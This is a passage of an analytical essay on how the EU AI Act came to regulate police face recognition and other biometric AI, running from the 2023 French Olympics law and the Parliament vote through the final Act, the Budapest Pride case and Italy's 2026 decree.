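In March 2023 the French parliament gave the coalition a concrete case by backing a law that allowed algorithmic video surveillance for the 2024 Paris Olympics. The version the National Assembly adopted would permit the surveillance until December 2024. Supporters said the software would flag abandoned packages and dangerous crowding but would not scan faces, though The Irish Times notes that it would detect gait and gestures.

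Face identification needs a database of known people. The football club FC Metz allegedly tried it to find banned fans, and the CNIL ruled the use of face recognition in its stadium unlawful in 2021. Behaviour detection software needs no such database and can alert an operator that someone has fallen or left a bag without identifying them, so even a total ban on RBI would not have covered it.

La Quadrature du Net still considered it biometric surveillance. In an article that Reclaim Your Face republished as *France becomes the first European country to legalise biometric surveillance*, it accused the government of lying by writing into the law that the technology was not biometric. It argued that the software constantly analyses people's bodies and movements. Thirty-eight organisations and more than 40 MEPs had raised the same objection. Whether they were right depends on the definition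 of biometric data. The GDPR's covers only data that can identify someone uniquely, and an outline of a running figure may not be enough to do that. The Council's own text had dropped that condition, which would have helped La Quadrature's case.

La Quadrature's better objection is that police decide in advance which behaviour counts as "suspicious", and an alert can lead officers to stop someone whom the system never identified. That is a serious worry about software that detects loitering, but much less so about software that detects unattended bags. La Quadrature also objected that staff could do the same job and that nobody had honestly evaluated whether the software helped. France's constitutional court approved the surveillance in May 2023. The following month, MEPs who wanted to extend the AI Act's bans to this kind of behavioural profiling lost by 27 votes.

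### Parliament votes for a ban

Support for a stronger ban had been building in Parliament for a year. After MEPs tabled their amendments in June 2022, Reclaim Your Face announced that 177 MEPs supported a stronger ban. The figure seems to include every member of a political group when only a few had tabled amendments on the group's behalf, so that 24 MEPs were counted as 158. But the 24 included Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat and one of the two lead negotiators. The other, the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, had earlier doubted that a ban was the right approach. He now supported all of the coalition's demands except the ban on retrospective use.

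The committees reached a compromise in May 2023. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) failed to win exceptions for live RBI, but it secured one for retrospective use by police investigating serious crimes, with a judge's permission. A month later, the EPP reopened the question in the full Parliament, which surprised other MEPs, according to Agence Europe. Its amendments would have allowed live RBI to find missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and locate suspects in serious crimes.

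Parliament rejected them on 14 June. The vote on missing people was close, at 300 to 268, a margin of 32. *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023) reports that Benifei accused the EPP of politicising the issue and breaking a pact. EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) calls the results "neither a knife-edge, nor a landslide", though it puts the narrowest majority on the biometric bans at 38, not 32. Parliament then adopted its whole position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

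*Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's official summary, shows how far Parliament went beyond the Commission's draft. It voted to ban all live RBI in public, categorisation by sensitive traits, predictive policing, and the untargeted collection of faces from the internet or CCTV to build databases. It also voted to ban emotion recognition in policing, border management, workplaces and education. Jakubowska, writing for EDRi, called the vote the campaign's biggest achievement so far but regretted the exception for retrospective use. MEPs had also rejected extra protection for migrants. Caterina Rodelli, quoted in Access Now's *Historic vote in the European Parliament*, said that Parliament had drawn a line "between the haves and the have nots".

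### The case for exceptions

The vote on missing people was understandably close. Checking faces at nearby stations for a few hours could save an abducted child's life, and most passers-by would only have their faces scanned and not matched. The EPP proposed text saying that in extraordinary circumstances the benefits, particularly to children's safety, could outweigh the risks. Commission vice-president Margrethe Vestager also favoured "strict guardrails" with room for cases such as terrorism or missing children, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*.

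Tudorache replied that Parliament had thought about safety, because police could still use remote biometric identification (RBI) after a serious crime. That exception does not help to prevent an attack or to find a child who has wandered off.

Governments also had a constitutional argument. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and voters will blame their own government for an attack. But this doesn't justify everything the governments wanted. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Maggiore and colleagues that the EU's Court of Justice reads the national security exception very narrowly, and that private companies that help with this work remain subject to EU law.

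The coalition still replied that exceptions for rare events require permanent equipment, which exposes everyone. EDRi warned that any exception would be "like creating a mass surveillance roadmap". Breyer, a Pirate Party MEP who worked with the campaign, took up the regulators' point about numbers. He told Heise that the Council's text could justify permanent face surveillance, because police are always looking for thousands of victims and suspects.

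This argument is persuasive for suspects but weaker for abducted children, because a judge could limit a search to one photograph, a few places and a single day. It also counts against Parliament's own compromise. Retrospective searches need cameras, stored footage and matching software, so much of the infrastructure would have survived the ban on live use. EDRi was consistent in wanting to ban both live and retrospective use. It also complained that the EPP offered no evidence for its claims about public safety. Figures on how often live RBI had found a child or prevented an attack would have made the dispute easier to judge.

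### The trilogues and the December deal

Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission first met on the evening of the June vote. Spain took over the Council's presidency in July and so negotiated for the governments. By November, Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* reported that Parliament might accept limited live remote biometric identification in return for other bans.

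The governments also resisted those other bans. Maggiore and colleagues quote Spain's ambassador, who in October called predictive policing "an important tool". Denmark argued that a ban on emotion recognition should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination. France wanted police to be able to search for violent extremists by signs of their religion or politics, such as a badge. That is a poor argument for biometric categorisation, because a badge is not a bodily feature and police could look for one without software that guesses beliefs from faces.

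Henning published the governments' proposed text for the final round in *The Member States' Wish List*. Since 2022, the governments had moved closer to Parliament's position on live remote biometric identification (RBI). Their text again required threats to life or safety to be imminent, allowed only a judge to authorise a search, and cut the list of crimes to 19 categories with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The exception for victims covered abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation, so a child who was merely lost no longer qualified. The governments had conceded little on retrospective RBI. Police would have to tell the authorities that they were using such a system, but would not need a judge's permission. The proposed ban on predictive policing applied only if police investigated someone solely because of a prediction, without reasonable suspicion or a meaningful human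 assessment.

The last round began on 6 December. An official who was there told Maggiore and colleagues that the negotiators reached the prohibitions only at six in the morning, after a night of talks on other matters. In *AI Act drama*, a press release issued more than 20 hours into the talks, AlgorithmWatch accused governments of pressing exhausted MEPs into an unacceptable deal. Spain was in a hurry because it wanted an agreement before the European elections in June 2024.

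Parliament's side was also divided. Citing Euractiv, Henning reports that Tudorache and Iratxe García Pérez, the Spanish leader of the social democrats in Parliament, seem to have supported the governments' demands for at least part of the talks. García Pérez's party was in government in Spain. Benifei, from the same political group, opposed the demands. At the coalition's event a year earlier, he had promised to do his best to get a complete ban in Parliament. Parliament's negotiators eventually agreed on counter-demands with more prohibitions. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* still listed the safeguards for police use of RBI among the open questions. The two sides reached a deal on 8 December, after more than 36 hours of talks.

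The positions compare as follows:

| Practice | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Governments' list, December 2023 | Deal, 8 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live RBI by police | Ban with three exceptions | Full ban | Ban with three narrower exceptions | Ban with exceptions for certain victims, suspects and terrorist threats |
| Retrospective RBI | High-risk, no ban | Ban, except for police pursuing serious crime with a judge's permission | High-risk, with notice to authorities | Police may search for people convicted or suspected of serious crime |
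| Emotion recognition | No ban | Ban in policing, borders, work and education | Ban in work and education | Ban in work and education |
| Categorisation by sensitive traits | No ban | Ban | Ban, unless the trait has a direct link to a crime or threat | Ban, extent unclear |
| Predictive policing | No ban | Ban | Very narrow ban | Partial ban |

The outcome on live RBI and emotion recognition was close to the governments' list. Parliament did better on retrospective searches, where the governments had wanted no ban, and apparently on categorisation. In EDRi's press release, *EU AI Act* (2023), Chander called the deal "mostly a shell of the AI law Europe really needs". Jakubowska said that the EU had taken steps "to legalise live public facial recognition across the bloc", but acknowledged that Parliament had fought hard to limit the damage.

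The negotiators had agreed on principles, but officials still had to turn them into legal text. The coalition could not yet tell, for example, which crimes would be serious enough to allow a retrospective search. By January 2024, Hahn was complaining that the Spanish presidency's written version differed from the deal on crucial points, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024).

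## The final law and its application, 2024 to 2026

Parliament approved the final text of the AI Act in March 2024, and ministers approved it in May. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force that August, and its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The final text clarified much of what the December 2023 deal had left vague, including which crimes justify biometric scanning of crowds.

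### Live identification by police

Article 5, headed *Prohibited AI practices*, bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification (RBI) in publicly accessible spaces, unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable" threat of a terrorist attack;
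- locating or identifying a suspect in an offence listed in Annex II, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

Annex II has 16 entries, half as many as the list in the Commission's proposal. EDRi had given two examples of minor offences covered by the earlier list. The final list omits one, forging administrative documents. It keeps environmental crime, the heading that covered the other, trafficking in endangered plants.

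The final law restored the exception for missing persons, which Parliament had narrowly rejected. The terrorism exception is broader than it appears, because an attack need only be foreseeable. A government that keeps its terrorism alert high for years could claim a foreseeable threat throughout, so the exception's reach depends largely on how strictly judges limit each search.

A judicial authority, or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding, must authorise each use in advance and limit its duration, area and targets. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. They cannot make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on a match. In an emergency they can start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours, a deadline the 2021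 draft lacked. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

Police cannot use any of this unless their own country has passed a law allowing it. That law must specify the permitted purposes and offences, and it can be stricter than the Act. National regulators also report each year on authorisations, and the Commission publishes the totals. Those figures should show how often judges refuse requests, but they need not include how often a search found anyone, which would be more useful in the dispute over abducted children.

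The ban also does not apply to companies acting for their own purposes, border control areas or national security work. Like the 2021 draft, it covers the use of live RBI but not its sale or installation, so EDRi's objection about idle networks still applies.

### Stored footage

The rules for retrospective searches are in Article 26(10), among the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems. Police looking for a particular suspect or convicted person need authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. An administrative authority can grant it if its decision is binding and open to review by a court. The Act requires that authority to be independent for live use, but not for retrospective searches. Article 26(10) does not list eligible offences or set a minimum sentence, so police could search for someone suspected of shoplifting.

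Police need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect", provided they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

Article 26(10) forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, criminal proceedings, a genuine threat of a crime or a specific missing person. Police could not identify everyone at a peaceful demonstration just to have their names. But if someone broke a window, police would have a link to a crime, and the software they used to find that person would still scan every face in the footage.

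### A robbery at a station

Suppose a man with a knife robs a kiosk at a railway station. Police have his picture from the kiosk's camera and expect him to pass through the station again that evening.

Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, police looking for an armed robbery suspect at a station could have asked a judge to let them scan passengers' faces live, if national law allowed it and armed robbery carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. If the suspect did not appear, they could have run facial recognition software on the station's recordings the next day without any authorisation under the Act. Two people would have had to confirm a match, and data protection law would still have applied.

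Parliament's 2023 text would have banned the live search. It would have allowed retrospective searches only with a judge's permission and for the serious crimes listed in Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, such as terrorism, drug trafficking and organised crime. A search for a man who robbed a kiosk on his own would not have qualified, however good the evidence. That is a harsh result for a violent crime, and it makes the governments' resistance easier to understand.

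The final law permits the live search if the country's law allows such searches for armed robbery and a judge approves a search for this man, in this station, for a limited time. If he had acted alone and without a weapon, the search would be illegal, because Annex II covers only "organised or armed robbery".

The weapon makes no difference to the rules on recordings. Matching the picture against a police database to learn the man's name looks like an initial identification, which needs no authorisation. If police already know who he is and want to trace his movements through a month of footage, they must request authorisation within 48 hours.

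### The other bans

The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, but police and border guards can still use it. That is hard to justify if EDRi is right that the technology is based on pseudo-science, since a wrong reading can do more harm at a border than in a classroom.

The AI Act bans the use of biometric data to infer a person's race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover inferring gender, age or disability. It also exempts "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", which, read broadly, would free the police from most of the ban.

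The strictest of these rules bans building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage, and it has no exception for police.

Predicting whether someone will commit a crime is illegal only if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits, so a developer may be able to avoid the ban by adding other evidence. Forecasts about places seem to fall outside the ban, so it probably does not cover Delia, an Italian police tool that links serial crimes and predicts where and when the next one might happen (Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, *AI Justice Atlas*, 2026).

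### Did the Act legalise live face recognition?

The coalition published its assessment in Reclaim Your Face's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024), which Jakubowska signed that spring as EDRi's Head of Policy. The assessment is hers and the campaign's rather than that of Naranjo, who left EDRi in 2024.

Jakubowska called the bans "full of holes" and the Act a potentially dystopian step "towards legalising live public facial recognition", which she said no EU country had ever explicitly allowed. She feared the Act could become a blueprint for mass surveillance. But she also thought it set a valuable precedent, because the EU had accepted, despite opposition from industry and conservative lawmakers, that some AI is incompatible with a democratic society and must be banned.

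The academic paper *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the final Act contains more prohibitions than the Commission proposed. It credits EDRi and other groups, along with the data protection authorities, with an important role in safeguarding rights.

"Legalising" is the wrong word for the Act's legal effect, because no police force gained the power to scan a crowd on 2 February 2025. The ban is complete in countries with no national law allowing such scans, and it now clearly forbids police from running watchlist cameras without such a law, as Belgian police did at Brussels airport.

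Data protection law is a weaker answer to the charge. The GDPR still binds companies, and the AI Act's Article 5 leaves prohibitions in other EU law intact. But when police use live biometric identification, the Act's rules replace the Law Enforcement Directive's article on biometric data, according to the Act's preamble. A police force that meets the Act's conditions no longer has to pass the separate test in that article, though it must still respect the Charter of Fundamental Rights.

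Jakubowska's warning about a blueprint is more convincing, as Italy's 2026 decree illustrates.

### The guidelines and Budapest Pride

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on the prohibitions. In January 2025, civil society groups including EDRi asked the Commission to interpret the bans broadly and to confirm that fairly simple software counts as AI, since an authority could otherwise escape a ban by using a cruder program. The Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) on 4 February, two days after the bans began to apply. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that versions in all the EU's official languages became available only on 29 July.

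By then Hungary had tested the rules. In March 2025 its parliament banned events such as Budapest Pride, saying the ban would protect children. It also extended police use of face recognition to all petty offences, including attending a banned march. Participants risked fines of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Police could send pictures of marchers to a state institute, which would compare them with official identity photographs.

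If police did this live, it would be plainly illegal, because attending a march is not an Annex II offence and does not carry a four-year sentence. Rights groups argued that the institute could return matches quickly enough for the system to count as real-time. If police instead took photographs and searched them days later, Article 5 would not apply. The safeguards in Article 26(10) were not yet in force, so the main protection was the Law Enforcement Directive. The case bears out EDRi's 2021 complaint that the line between live and retrospective use is in the wrong place for protesters.

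The march went ahead on 28 June, and organisers put the crowd at well over 100,000, far more than in earlier years. Police later said they would not penalise those who attended. The threat of face recognition did not keep crowds away, as the campaign's argument about chilling effects might have suggested it would. But the ban had turned Pride into a protest against the government, and the size of the crowd does not show how many teachers or civil servants stayed at home.

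Enforcement is another weakness. Companies that break Article 5 face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, a compliance guide. Each country decides how far fines apply to its public authorities. A government that wants to identify marchers is unlikely to punish its own police for identifying them, which leaves enforcement to the courts and the Commission.

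### Italy switches it on

In 2021 Italy's data protection authority refused to approve a live face recognition system for the interior ministry, because no law provided for it. As of June 2026, the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice still listed the police's face recognition system as working only in non-real-time mode.

Italy's Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026 supplied the missing law and took effect on 30 September (NT+ Diritto, *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale*, 2026). The next day, the trade press reported it under the headline *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026).

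Ivan Cimmarusti's *Facial Recognition*, an article in the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, describes the version that ministers approved in August. Police could use live RBI to prevent specific threats and to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They would have to create a separate database for each purpose. A public prosecutor would authorise the search for up to fifteen days, renewable for another fifteen, and would specify the area and the people sought. The permitted purposes closely follow Article 5, much as Jakubowska had predicted.

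*Italian AI Act decrees* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy noze, explains that in Italy judges authorise live RBI in criminal investigations, while prosecutors authorise it for prevention, a role that some members of the governing majority had wanted to give to judges. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary, which helps the government's case. But in *Prokuratuur* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to authorise access to phone location data. A challenger could argue that the same reasoning applies to live RBI.

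Padella (2026) objects instead, in *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia*, that in urgent cases police could start by merely notifying the prosecutor, even orally, whereas the AI Act requires prior authorisation. This objection leaves out the Act's exception for emergencies. An oral notice is compatible with that exception if police also make a proper request for authorisation within 24 hours.

Cimmarusti is more concerned about deletion. Police would have to delete anything they collected without authorisation, except data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis", and the August text did not list those bases. The data protection authority had warned in July that such a general exception would substantially weaken existing safeguards. The Act's preamble also exempts input that police lawfully acquired under other rules. That exemption could reasonably cover the ordinary CCTV recording but should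 not cover the biometric matches, and the decree would have been safer if it had explicitly excluded them.

The campaign and the regulators had more success with stored footage. The draft would have allowed automatic biometric processing of everyone present at a venue. The data protection authority objected that this did not fit Article 26(10), which permits targeted searches for suspected or convicted people. At the end of July, a Commission spokesperson said that using AI to track people's daily movements in public was clearly prohibited, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026). Government sources replied that Italy would respect the AI Act.

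Ministers then changed the text. Vinciguerra (2026) reports in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* that cameras in squares, stadiums and marches can record, but cannot process faces in advance. Police can use face recognition only after a crime, and only to confirm the identity of someone they already suspect. They must delete the images after seven days, though noze adds that they can keep them longer during an investigation. This is stricter than the Act, which lets police use face recognition to find an unknown suspect. In the station example, Italian police would need a suspect before they could search the recordings.

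### The Digital Omnibus

The data protection authority had relied on Article 26(10), the authorisation rule for retrospective searches. Soon afterwards, in July 2026, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the AI Act. As noze explains, it moved the main obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 26(10) is one of the duties on users of high-risk systems, and the Act classes RBI as a stand-alone high-risk use, so the delay almost certainly applies to it.

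The postponement does not affect the ban on live RBI, and the Law Enforcement Directive still requires retrospective searches to be strictly necessary and to have a basis in law. But for another year, countries without rules like Italy's do not have to make their police seek the Act's 48-hour authorisation. Antigone, an Italian rights group, argued that the postponement made it more important for national lawmakers not to add loopholes of their own.

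The Omnibus also added two prohibited practices to Article 5, bringing the total to ten. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI-generated sexual or intimate content made without consent, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Commission must consider every year whether the list of prohibitions needs changing, so campaigners can keep asking for the bans they did not get. The nudification ban is only modest encouragement, though, because governments had no use of their own to protect, whereas they do with face recognition.

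### Naranjo after EDRi

Since leaving EDRi, Naranjo has worked as an independent expert. In September 2025 he worked with trade unions again, as he had on his 2021 article about workplace surveillance. *Europe’s Digital Future Demands Public Ownership And Worker Control* (Goudriaan and Naranjo, 2025) addresses the use of AI in public services. His co-author, Jan Willem Goudriaan, leads EPSU, the European federation of public service unions, which sponsored the piece.

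They worry that public bodies will feed confidential health, court and school records into large language models, and that those records are exposed to US law because American companies dominate data infrastructure. They want publicly owned European clouds, including some owned by workers, and a legal right for staff to bargain over the AI they use. They cite Palantir's growing role in German policing as a reason for strict oversight, but do not discuss face recognition. Public ownership would not settle the campaign's main concern, because police could search footage just as easily on a public cloud as on a private one.

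They call for "full and timely implementation" of the AI Act and oppose pausing its rules for high-risk systems because they think a pause would damage public trust. Ten months later, the Omnibus postponed those rules.
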